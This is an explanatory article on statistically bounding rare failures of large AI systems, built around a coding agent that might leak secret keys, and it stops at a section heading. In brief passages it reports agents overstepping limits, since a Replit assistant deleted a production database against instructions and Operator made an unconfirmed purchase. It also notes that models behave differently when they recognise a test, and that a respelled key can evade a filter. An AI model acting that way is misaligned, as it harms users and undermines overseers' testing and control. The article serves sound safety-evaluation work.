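# Bounding the behaviour of AI systems that are too large to test exhaustively

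## What a bound on behaviour claims, and how to state one

A bound on the behaviour of an AI system is a stated limit on whether, or how often, the system does a particular thing, together with the conditions under which the limit holds. A developer might want to show that a medical chatbot never recommends a lethal dose, or that a coding assistant deletes a customer's files in fewer than one job in a million. Testing alone rarely establishes such a bound, because a large language model (the kind of neural network behind such tools) accepts and produces far more sequences of text than anyone can check. People who need a bound borrow methods from several fields. Statisticians use samples to calculate limits on failure rates, formal verification researchers prove properties of programs and small networks, interpretability researchers study how a network computes its outputs, and security engineers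 build barriers around software they do not trust.

The need for bounds has grown with AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes some of their public failures. An assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Internal assessments had rated both agents as capable. An agent can have a good average score on a set of tasks and still fail in either of these ways.

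### Why nobody can list the outputs

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) gives the vocabulary sizes of 12 recent models, and they run from 32,768 to 200,019, so 100,000 is a fair round figure. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The surrounding software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and feeds the longer text back in. The loop stops when the draw produces a special end-of-text token or when the output reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole output y₁, y₂, …, y_L in reply to a prompt x is the product of the steps:

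P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1})

With 100,000 possible tokens at each of 1,000 positions, there are 100,000^1000 = 10^5000 possible outputs for a single prompt. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would check about 3 × 10^16 in a year. There are also 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, and a coding agent may read far more than 1,000 tokens before it acts.

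Nearly all of these sequences are gibberish with negligible probability, which suggests checking only the likely ones. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) do this for one prompt at a time in *BEAVER*. Their program starts with the most probable continuations and tracks exactly how much probability remains unresolved. They capped responses at 16 tokens in one of their three tasks and at 32 in the other two, whereas a coding session runs to many thousands. They say the approach is limited by the explosion of the search space as outputs get longer.

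Because the software draws tokens at random, one prompt can lead to many different outputs. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) points out that a single refusal shows only that one output was safe, not how probable harmful outputs are. That probability can also depend on the temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled one model's replies to one prompt at two temperatures. They saw no harmful replies at 0.7 and four at 1.0.

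### The coding agent, and the terms

Suppose a company runs a coding agent, a language model that works in a loop, reading files, running commands, opening web pages and submitting code. The agent handles 10 million sessions a year. Some of the files contain secret keys, the strings of characters that unlock databases and payment accounts. The agent must almost never send a key outside the company.

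The *event* is the precisely defined thing that the system must not do, or must do only rarely. "Leaks a key" is too vague. The company has to decide whether to count an expired key, a key in a private message to a contractor, or a key that the agent split across two messages, because each decision changes the rate.

A *detector* is the program, model or person that decides whether the event occurred in a given output. Papers also call it an oracle, judge or classifier. A plain text search for the company's keys takes little compute but misses any key that the agent has re-encoded. A second language model might catch those keys but will make its own mistakes. Detector errors affect the measured rate. If the detector misses one leak in five, the true rate is 1.25 times the measured rate. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators check automated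 scoring against human judgement on a representative sample. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

The *test distribution* is the mix of inputs the evaluator samples from, and the *deployment distribution* is the mix the system receives in use. A result about one applies to the other only with an extra assumption linking them. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, explains why. If all the failures sit in a region of the input space that the test almost never samples but real users visit constantly, the test can find no failures while the deployed system fails most of the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that models increasingly recognise some tasks as evaluations and behave differently on them, which is evidence that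 the gap is real for language models.

An *upper bound* is the most the event rate can be, and a *lower bound* is the least it can be. Only an upper bound supports a claim of safety. People often confuse the two because most testing consists of looking for failures, and the failures found give lower bounds. Nazeri and colleagues, for example, add up the probabilities of the harmful outputs their search finds. The sum can never exceed the true probability of harm, so it can show that a model is unsafe but, as Wadhwa and colleagues observe, not that it is safe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies the same reasoning to severity, treating the worst behaviour an assessment finds as only a lower bound on the worst the model could do.

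Tests can give an upper bound on a system's failure rate under a fixed distribution of prompts, but not on its capability. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) calls it a commonplace that tests bound capability only from below. This is correct, because a capability is what the system could do under the best prompting anyone might ever find, and no finite set of attempts exhausts that. A rate under a fixed distribution is an average, which a random sample can bound from both sides. Kaur calculates that zero failures in 520 independent prompts gives a modest upper bound of 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, at 95% confidence.

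A *confidence level* is how often a statistical procedure gives a correct bound over repeated use. At 95%, up to one bound in twenty is wrong even when the evaluator makes no mistakes, and the evaluator can't tell which. A *sound* method never gives a wrong bound when its assumptions hold.

The last two terms describe how much access to the model a method needs. A *black-box* method uses only inputs and outputs. A *white-box* method also uses the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and its internal activations (the numbers it computes while running). Some methods, such as the BEAVER program, fall in between. BEAVER does not use weights or activations, but it needs the full list of next-token probabilities. Developers and people who have downloaded a model's weights can therefore use it, but it does not work on a model available only through an ordinary commercial interface.

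### Four kinds of claim

The sentence "the agent will not leak keys" can stand for any of four claims, and each needs different evidence.

An *impossibility claim* says that an event occurs for no input in a named set, and it needs a proof. The first step is to write a *specification*, the exact mathematical statement of the property. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2025) describes a specification as conditions on the input paired with conditions on the output. A verification program then searches for an input that meets the input conditions but produces an output that breaks the output conditions. The property holds if the program proves that no such input exists, and a single counterexample refutes it. Some verification methods settle every case given enough time, but they become very slow on large networks. Others analyse a simplified version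 of the network. These methods are sound, meaning that any property they prove does hold, but they raise false alarms, so a failed proof leaves the question open. Dolcetti and colleagues report that the benchmark networks in the field's main competition have at most a few million parameters, compared with hundreds of billions for some language models.

Language models add a difficulty unrelated to size. The final step of the computation gives every token a probability above zero, so unless the software discards unlikely tokens, every string, including the company's keys, has some tiny chance of appearing. The claim "The model cannot output a key" is then strictly false. An impossibility claim has to be about something else, such as a version of the model that always picks the most likely token, or an upper limit on the probability of a leak that holds for every prompt in the set.

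A *rate bound* is a claim, at a stated confidence level, that the event's rate under a named distribution is at most p. The evidence is the number of events a detector finds in a random sample from that distribution. A fresh sample from the same distribution refutes the bound if it contains more leaks than a rate of p could plausibly produce. One leak does not refute a bound of 1 in 10 million, since the bound allows for some leaks. A critic can also challenge the assumptions, for instance by showing that many of the sampled sessions were near-copies of each other. A rate bound over ordinary use does not hold against an attacker, who picks inputs to cause the leak.

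A *rate estimate* is a best guess at the rate, with no guarantee that the true rate lies below it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a method of this kind for harmful outputs, as a guide to deployment decisions. Nazeri and colleagues criticise earlier work on rare outputs for giving only empirical estimates, without theoretical guarantees on their accuracy. That is fair, though a company might learn more from a well-founded guess of 1 in 50 million than from a guaranteed bound of 1 in 174. The evidence for an estimate is how close the method's past estimates came to rates that were later measured directly. Large errors on measurable cases discredit the method. An individual estimate is hard to refute when the event is too rare to measure, which is a reason to treat it with some suspicion.

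An *enforcement claim* is a claim that something outside the model prevents the event, whatever the model outputs. For example, the company could run its agent in a sandbox, an isolated machine, whose only route to the internet passes through a filter that blocks registered keys. The company then needs evidence about the sandbox and the filter, rather than about the 10^5000 possible outputs. A single way around these barriers refutes the claim, such as a forgotten network port or a key that the agent spelled backwards. Engineers can also prove that a filter meets its specification when the specification itself is wrong. Dolcetti and colleagues stress that a system is safe only if all its components and their interactions are safe, and they name the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, as a source of new points of attack. An enforcement claim also applies to only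 one deployment, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can run them without the filter.

In practice, arguments often combine these. Wadhwa and colleagues compute sound bounds for individual prompts, then sample prompts at random to make a statement about the whole distribution. That statement has a confidence level because it relies on sampling.

### How rare is rare enough

The company decides it can tolerate one expected leak a year. It runs 10 million sessions a year, so the leak rate must be at most 10^−7 per session.

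If leaks occur independently across sessions, a system with one expected leak per year has a 63% chance of at least one leak in any given year. A company that wants a 95% chance of a year without leaks needs a rate no higher than about 1 in 195 million sessions.

The required rate falls in proportion to volume, so a system that was safe enough in a pilot can become unsafe just because more people use it. The required rate also falls as severity rises. Rabanser and colleagues use the classical definition of risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. Suppose a leaked key to a test server costs $1,000 to clean up, a leaked key to the payments database costs $10 million, and the company accepts an expected loss of $10,000 a year from each. The test server key may then leak ten times a year, and the payments database key once in a thousand years.

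| Event | Sessions a year | Tolerance | Highest acceptable rate per session |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any live key leaks | 100,000 | 1 a year | 1 in 100,000 |
| Any live key leaks | 10 million | 1 a year | 1 in 10 million |
| Any live key leaks | 1 billion | 1 a year | 1 in 1 billion |
| Test-server key leaks | 10 million | 10 a year | 1 in 1 million |
| Payments-database key leaks | 10 million | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 10 billion |

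The two kinds of key differ by a factor of 10,000, which is a good reason to define them as separate events. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes this pattern of mostly benign failures and a few catastrophic ones as common among agents. A single average over both would mostly reflect the benign failures. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their overall reliability score for a similar reason, since an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% can still average well.

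Aviation has worked this way for decades. Under the US aviation regulator's circular *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), major failure conditions should be "improbable" and catastrophic ones "extremely improbable". The International Federation of Airworthiness, an aviation safety body, shows how to derive a number for "extremely improbable" from a goal of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours from all systems together. If a large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could each kill, each condition may occur at most once per billion hours. The coding agent's limit might need to be divided in the same way. If leaking a key were one of ten ways the agent could cause a serious incident, and the company tolerated one serious incident a year in total, an equal split would limit key leaks to 1 in 100 million sessions. Here the tolerance of one a year is for key leaks alone,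 so the limit remains 1 in 10 million sessions.

Thresholds for the gravest harms are much lower. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches how a developer might argue that a system is safe enough. The sketch defines unacceptable risk as a probability of 10^−7 or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. For a system that runs 10 million sessions a year, that threshold is 10^−14 per session.

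### Writing the claim down

Published results often omit information that readers need to check them. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials for a yes-or-no harm. Official guidance does not solve this problem. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to define precisely, and in advance, what they measure, because the definition limits what they can later claim. But its document mostly concerns tests of capability. It leaves out the interpretation of results and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the coding agent's claim depends on both.

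Apart from the event and the rate, the unit is the item most likely to be wrong. Kaur's example is the model card (the public fact sheet) for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported a response more harmful than a fixed refusal for 4 of 328 prompts. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% per prompt. The evaluators had drawn five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card did not give the number of harmful responses. Users receive responses, and nobody can calculate the rate per response from the published figures. The problem is worse for attacks by human testers, because a hundred probes from one expert, each based on the reply to the last, count as only one trial.

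For the coding agent, the session is the natural unit because a leak can take several steps. The agent may read a key, copy it into a configuration file and publish the file an hour later. A team that measures single responses has to convert its result to a rate per session. If a session has at most 40 responses, a rate of at most 1 in 400 million per response guarantees a rate of at most 1 in 10 million per session, regardless of how the leaks cluster.

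The claim also has to specify which inputs it covers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second is more uncertain because the test contains only some of those questions. The statement "the agent leaked no keys in our test suite" covers only the fixed questions, but the company needs a claim about the wider population and has to define that population.

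A bound should also specify the system it covers, including the model version, sampling settings, tools and permissions. The BEAVER paper is a good example. Wadhwa and colleagues write that its guarantees hold for the weights they verified, the prompts they studied, sampling at temperature 1, the cap on response length and a stated tolerance for unresolved probability. An agent needs a longer list, since a new tool can open a new route out of the company without any change to the weights. The international network warns that providers sometimes serve a model in a degraded state after compressing its weights or changing a configuration, so a version name may not identify the model exactly.

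Put together, the claim that the company would like to be able to make reads roughly as follows.

> The agent sends a key on the live-key register, whole or in pieces, plain or re-encoded, to an address outside the company's network in at most 1 in 10 million sessions. This bound applies to employees' sessions of the kind logged from July to September 2026, at a confidence level of 95%. It covers model version 4.2 at temperature 1, with file access, a command line and a web browser. It assumes the detector misses at most one leak in five, and the rate already allows for those misses.

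The claim stops applying when the system gets a new model version or a new tool, or when it is offered to customers whose sessions look different. Buhl and colleagues include a similar expiry in their sketch. It allows for one year of expected improvement from better prompting and supporting software, and the developer has to argue the case again once the system has improved by more than that.

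## Bounding a failure rate from test samples

The coding company wants to show that its agent leaks a key in at most 1 in 10 million sessions. The direct way is to draw sessions at random from the logged traffic, run the agent on them and count the leaks. Suppose the team runs 30,000 sessions and the detector finds no leaks. The true rate could still be well above zero, and how far above depends on the number of sessions run.

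### No leaks in 30,000 sessions

Assume for now that the detector is perfect, that the sessions are independent, and that they resemble sessions in real use. If each session leaks with probability p, the chance that all n sessions are clean is (1 − p)^n. With 30,000 sessions, an agent that leaks once in 1,000 sessions has about a 1 in 10 trillion chance of a clean run, while one that leaks once in 100,000 has a 74% chance.

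The upper bound is the rate at which the chance of a clean run has fallen to α, the share of wrong bounds the team is willing to accept. Setting (1 − p)^n = α and solving for p gives

p = 1 − α^(1/n)

If the true rate is higher than this bound, a run with no failures has a probability below α, so the team rarely announces a bound that is too low. At 95% confidence, α is 0.05. For large n, α^(1/n) is close to 1 + (ln α)/n, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. In small samples, the rule gives a slightly higher, and therefore safer, bound. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports an upper limit of 13.9% for 0 events among 20 components, where the rule of three gives 15%.

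The bound after 30,000 clean sessions is 1 in 10,000. At 10 million sessions a year, that still allows 1,000 leaks a year, and the tolerance is one. Meeting the target takes about 30 million clean sessions, or three years of the company's traffic. *R-BED* (2026) gives 29, 299 and 2,995 clean trials as enough to show rates below 10%, 1% and 0.1%. Each further tenfold reduction in the rate takes about ten times as many tests.

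A good agent may also fail such a test. An agent that leaks in exactly 1 in 10 million sessions would leak three times, on average, in 30 million, and would have only a 5% chance of no leaks. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true leak rate of about 1 in 285 million.

Public safety benchmarks are far smaller. The largest of the eight that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. By Kaur's calculation, a model that responds harmfully to 1 prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance of giving no harmful responses on a 520-prompt benchmark. The same benchmark is quite informative about a failure rate of 1 in 100, because a model with that rate has only a 0.5% chance of giving no harmful responses.

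### When the test does find leaks

The Clopper-Pearson method extends the same reasoning to samples with failures. If x of the n sessions leaked, the upper bound is the rate p at which the chance of seeing x or fewer leaks has fallen to α:

Σ (from k = 0 to x) C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k) = α

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n sessions leak. When x = 0, only one term remains and the equation reduces to the zero-failure formula. For other values of x, a computer solves it numerically.

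| Leaks found | Upper bound from 30,000 sessions | Sessions needed to show 1 in 10 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 30 million |
| 1 | 1 in 6,300 | 47 million |
| 2 | 1 in 4,800 | 63 million |
| 3 | 1 in 3,900 | 78 million |
| 10 | 1 in 1,800 | 170 million |

These are one-sided bounds, which allow the whole 5% for the risk of setting the upper limit too low. Nazeri and colleagues use two-sided bounds, which split the 5% equally between that risk and the risk of setting the lower limit too high. With no failures in n tests, their upper limit is therefore 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), or about 3.7/n at 95% confidence, so 30,000 clean sessions give an upper limit of 1 in 8,100. Anyone comparing published bounds has to check which version each one uses.

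The more familiar error bar, an average plus or minus about two standard errors, is useless here. When no session leaks, the standard error is zero, so the formula gives an upper bound of zero. The formula relies on the bell-curve approximation. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) cites a position paper in which Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova advise against this approximation for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred datapoints. For rare events even 30,000 datapoints are too few, because the approximation is accurate only when there are a reasonable number of failures.

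### Allowing for leaks the detector misses

The bounds above apply only to *detected* leaks. Suppose the team tries its detector on 50 sessions known to contain a leak, and it catches 40. Because 50 is a small sample, the true catch rate could be well below 80%, so multiplying the bound by 1.25 to account for missed leaks could still leave it too low.

If the true leak rate is p and the catch rate is s, detected leaks occur at a rate d = s × p, so p = d/s. Dividing an upper bound on d by a lower bound on s therefore gives an upper bound on p. Either bound could be wrong, so the team splits its 5% error allowance between them.

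1. With 2.5% for the detected rate, 30,000 sessions without a detected leak give d ≤ 1 − 0.025^(1/30,000), or 1.23 in 10,000.
2. With 2.5% for the catch rate, the lower bound is the value of s at which catching 40 or more out of 50 would have only a 2.5% chance. That value is 66%.
3. Dividing, p ≤ 1.23/0.66, or about 1.9 in 10,000.

The chance that at least one of the two bounds is wrong is at most 2.5% + 2.5% = 5%, so the result holds at 95% confidence. At that confidence, there could be up to about 1,900 leaks a year. The company's draft claim relied on the detector missing at most one leak in five. Catching 40 of 50 known leaks does not establish that, and the detector would have had to catch at least 46. Testing it on more known leaks would help somewhat. If it caught 400 of 500, the lower bound on the catch rate would be 76% and the upper bound on the leak rate would be 1.6 in 10,000.

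False alarms matter too. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, handle both kinds of error for language models that judge other models' outputs. If the judge flags a share TPR of the real failures and a share FPR of the harmless outputs, then

flagged rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate

The practical methods estimate the judge's true and false positive rates from a small set of outputs that people have labelled, and make the pass mark stricter to allow for the uncertainty in both estimates. In one comparison, with 100 human labels, 10,000 judge labels and a tolerated failure rate of 25%, these methods did clearly worse than an ideal version given the judge's exact error rates.

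At a leak rate of 1 in 10,000, the approach needs changes. A random set of 100 sessions would contain a leak only about 1% of the time, so the team has to plant leaks to measure the catch rate. False alarms would also outnumber real leaks. In 30,000 sessions, a judge with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would flag about 30 clean sessions, while the agent would produce about three leaks. The simplest fix is for a person to read every flagged session, which removes the false alarms but doesn't find the leaks the judge missed. The planted leaks are probably the weakest part of the calculation, because engineers plant the kinds of leak they have thought of, and the judge may do worse on other kinds.

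### What breaks the calculation

The formulas treat 30,000 sessions as 30,000 independent pieces of evidence. Suppose the team wrote 1,200 task templates and generated 25 variants of each. If the agent handles one variant safely, it will probably handle the other 24 safely too, so they add little evidence. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. Kaur calculates that 25 variants with a correlation of only 0.1 give a design effect of 3.4, which would make the 30,000 sessions equivalent to about 8,800 independent ones. This number is a rough guide, and Kaur warns against putting it into the Clopper-Pearson formula, recommending instead a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own failure rate.

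For average scores, the usual remedy is the clustered standard error, which Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) brought to language model evaluation. It treats a cluster as one observation if all its questions succeed or fail together, counts each question fully if they are unrelated, and falls between the two if they are partly related. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such calculations, cites clustered standard errors more than three times as large as those calculated without clustering. Messing (2026), as summarised in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

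A run with no failures can't be used to estimate ρ or a clustered error, because every outcome is the same. The cautious alternative is to count templates instead of sessions. If none of the 1,200 templates produced a leak in any variant, the chance that a new template produces one is at most 1 in 400. The same bound applies to the leak rate per session, since a group of 25 sessions is at least as likely to contain a leak as any single one of them. This bound is 25 times weaker than 1 in 10,000, but it holds however similar the variants are. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* faces the same choice on a smaller scale, with no failures in 20 components or in 54 combinations of component and operating regime. Counting combinations gives an upper limit of 5.4%, but the paper bases its verdict on the weaker limit of 13.9% from counting components.

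Clumps of failures can reveal near-duplicate prompts, as can a text-similarity search. A report that gives the number of prompts but not the number of templates is a warning sign. None of the nine developer documents in Kaur's review contains the information needed to make the correction. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 call for comments on draft guidance, acknowledges that consistent practices are only beginning to emerge.

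Stopping when the results look good is harder for outsiders to detect. Suppose the team wants to show that an agent leaks in fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions. It stops at 30,000 sessions if there were no leaks. If there was one, it continues to 47,000, where the ordinary formula still allows one leak, then if necessary to 63,000, which allows two, and 78,000, which allows three. Each of these bounds has a 5% error rate when used alone, but together they give an agent whose true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 about an 11% chance of passing. Checking at more sample sizes raises that chance further. Restarting the count after each leak is worse, because five attempts give the same agent a 23% chance of at least one clean run. The signs are an odd sample size that nobody fixed in advance, or a log with more sessions than the report.

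Sequential bounds solve this because they remain valid whenever the team stops. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains them as a bet against the hypothesis under test, at odds that are fair if the hypothesis is true. Here the hypothesis is that the agent leaks in at least 1 in 10,000 sessions. The team starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 0.99999/0.9999 after every clean session, and divides it by 10 after every leak. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the stake stays the same on average, and if the rate is higher, it shrinks. The chance that it *ever* reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore check the stake after every session and, as soon as it reaches 20, announce with 95% confidence that the leak rate is below 1 in 10,000. That takes about 33,300 sessions if none leak, compared with 30,000 for the fixed test, and each leak adds about 25,600 more clean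 sessions.

Some sequential bounds are too loose for rare events. After 30,000 samples without a failure, the formula in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an upper limit of about 1%, a hundred times the limit from the bet. The formula's limit is looser because its margin shrinks only with the square root of the sample size.

Testers often use earlier results to choose which prompts to try next. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that such tests cannot measure average performance, because the sample no longer represents any fixed mix of inputs. They instead use betting to test the claim that no sizeable group of inputs has a success rate below a set threshold. Their method sometimes reached a conclusion after as few as 20 observations. A passed audit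 shows that the system is robust in general only if the auditor would eventually have found any weak group that existed, which is a strong assumption.

A company rarely tests for only one kind of incident. If it tests the agent for 20 kinds and states a 95% bound for each, the chance that at least one bound is wrong could be 64% if the errors are independent. By the *union bound*, the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances, so allowing each bound a 0.25% chance of error keeps the total at most 5%. Since ln 0.0025 is about −6, the rule of three becomes a rule of six, and the team needs 60,000 clean sessions instead of 30,000 to put all 20 rates below 1 in 10,000.

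The same arithmetic applies when a team tests 20 versions of the agent and releases one that showed no leaks. If all 20 leak at a rate of 1 in 10,000, there is again a 64% chance that at least one shows no leaks in a run of 30,000. A reader of the final report would see only that one test. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, found a similar problem in rankings. With six models and 1,497 shared questions, claims that one model beat another held up only after an analysis that compared the models question by question and corrected for the number of comparisons.

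A union bound needs a finite list of events, but some definitions have adjustable settings, such as k and t in "sends more than k characters of a key within t minutes". Blohm (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Black-Box Systems*, uses one random sample to cover a whole family of properties. The required sample size depends on the family's VC dimension, which measures its flexibility as the largest number of data points that its members can split in every possible way. The bound still holds if the team chooses k and t after seeing the data, provided that it fixed the family beforehand and no session in the sample violates the chosen property.

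The last fault is reusing the test set after a fix. Engineers find a leak, retrain the agent until that session is clean, and run the same 30,000 sessions again. All of them pass, but this result provides little evidence about the leak rate, because the engineers used these sessions to decide what to fix. A sign of this fault is a large gap between the leak rates on the old test set and on new sessions of the same kind.

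The remedy is to draw a fresh sample for every new version and restart the count from zero. This applies even after a small fix. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that a bad fix can make a program worse without limit, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is a long run without failures after it. Their argument is even stronger for a language model, because retraining can change behaviour on inputs unrelated to the fix. One way to keep tests fresh is to hide them from developers. The US standards institute does this in an evaluation programme that began in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

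### Rates that testing cannot reach

Engineers of flight-control software faced the same problem. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion on a 10-hour flight. At that maximum rate, the system would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing, or 1.14 million years on one test unit. With 10,000 units the first failure would take an average of 114 years, and they thought testers could rarely afford more than ten units.

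They allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the testing time falls from a million years to 32 years for a system that receives one input an hour, and to 16 months for one that receives one a day. The coding agent resembles the exception in one respect, because the company can run thousands of copies at once. If a session costs $1, 30 million sessions would cost $30 million, which is expensive but possible as long as the model does not change before the test ends. Testing to the limit for the payments-database key, 1 in 10 billion, would take 30 billion sessions. Testing to the threshold for the most serious harms, 10^−14 per session, would take 300 trillion, or 30 million years of the company's traffic. To bound rates this low, an evaluator needs to do more than count failures, for example by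 using importance sampling or extrapolating from less extreme behaviour.

Both 1993 papers considered ways around the problem, including fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli fitted such a *reliability growth model* to a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% to 0.08% per input over six versions. The model predicted that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found diminishing returns in real test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Returns diminish because testing finds the frequent bugs early and leaves the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini report that in some large systems, about a third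 of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Another idea was redundancy, in which separately written programs vote on each output. If three programs each fail once in a million runs and their failures are independent, the majority would be wrong in at most about 3 runs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can confirm independence without observing joint failures, which are too rare to observe. At higher failure rates, where joint failures could be observed, Knight and Leveson had run 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that they failed together far more often than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are hard for everyone, a cause of joint failure that better programming teams would not remove.

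This also applies to a company that puts a second language model in front of its agent as a monitor. If each fails in 1 in 10,000 sessions and their failures are independent, both fail in 1 in 100 million sessions, which would meet the target. Without evidence of independence, the company can only be sure that they fail together no more often than the more reliable one fails, which is 1 in 10,000 sessions. *R-BED* uses this weaker limit whenever the dependence between two controls is unknown.

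*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding level, even though it recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini preferred to design the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely so heavily on the software. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which an assessor could not assume a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software, however good the evidence.

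### What prior evidence can add

The calculations so far use only the test results. A Bayesian would also use what the company knows about how it built the agent, how earlier versions behaved, and what reviewers found. They would express this knowledge as a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible leak rates, and update it with the test results to get a *posterior*.

A simple family of priors represents background knowledge as b clean sessions already seen. After n further clean sessions, there is a 95% probability that the rate is below about 3/(b + n). With b = 0, this is the rule of three. If an earlier version of the agent ran for 20 million clean sessions and the company counts them in full, it needs only 10 million more to reach its target. If the earlier record is irrelevant, the new sessions support an upper bound of only 1 in 3.3 million.

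Littlewood and Strigini favoured the Bayesian approach but still found that, without strong prior belief, a test could not justify confidence in reliability far beyond its own length. With no useful prior knowledge, a program that has run for t hours without failure has an even chance of running for another t. To conclude after 1,000 hours without failure that a program has an even chance of lasting a million, the assessor in one of their examples must already have given it a 46% chance before the test. The test raised the assessor's estimate by only four percentage points.

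The shape of the prior matters as much as its strength. If a company is 90% sure before testing that its agent meets the target, many different priors fit that belief, and 30,000 clean sessions affect them differently. If the company puts 90% on the agent never leaking and 10% on it leaking once in 10,000 sessions, its confidence rises to 99.4%. If it puts the 10% on one leak in a million sessions instead, its confidence rises only to 90.3%, because an agent with that leak rate would also nearly always pass. If it puts 90% on a rate exactly on target and 10% on a rate just above it, no realistic number of clean sessions would noticeably change its confidence.

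*Conservative Bayesian inference* deals with this by having the assessor state only a few probabilities that the evidence supports, such as the chance that the failure rate lies in each of several ranges. Of all the priors that fit those statements, the method then uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, find this prior for the chance that a program will handle its next m tasks without failure. It puts all the probability for each range at a single failure rate. They stress that the worst prior for this question need not be the worst for another, such as whether the failure rate is below p.

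This is better practice than choosing a convenient curve, but it adds no evidence and still needs a model of how failures occur. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, produce dangerously optimistic claims. The companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), includes doubts about independence in the prior and finds, counterintuitively, that when the prior evidence is weak, a longer run without failures can lower a cautious assessor's confidence. A long clean run fits a reliable program, but it also fits an unreliable one whose successive tests tend to repeat the same outcome, and weak prior evidence cannot rule that out. For the coding agent, the company should establish how varied its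 test sessions are before paying for 30 million of them.

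## Estimating events too rare to appear in testing

Counting leaks treats a clean session in which the agent had a 1 in 50 chance of leaking a key the same as one in which it had a 1 in 50 billion chance. A tester who can read the model's token probabilities can tell the two apart. The methods in this section use such information, or make the event artificially common, to study rates that would otherwise take millions of sessions to observe. None of them gives an upper bound, so they can't replace the 30 million clean sessions. They can show that a system is worse than its test results suggest, and some can give a reasonable guess at the rate.

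Ordinary tests can miss a lot of risk. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports tests of five models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely token. It gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests when 10,000 replies to each were sampled at random.

### Extrapolating from near misses

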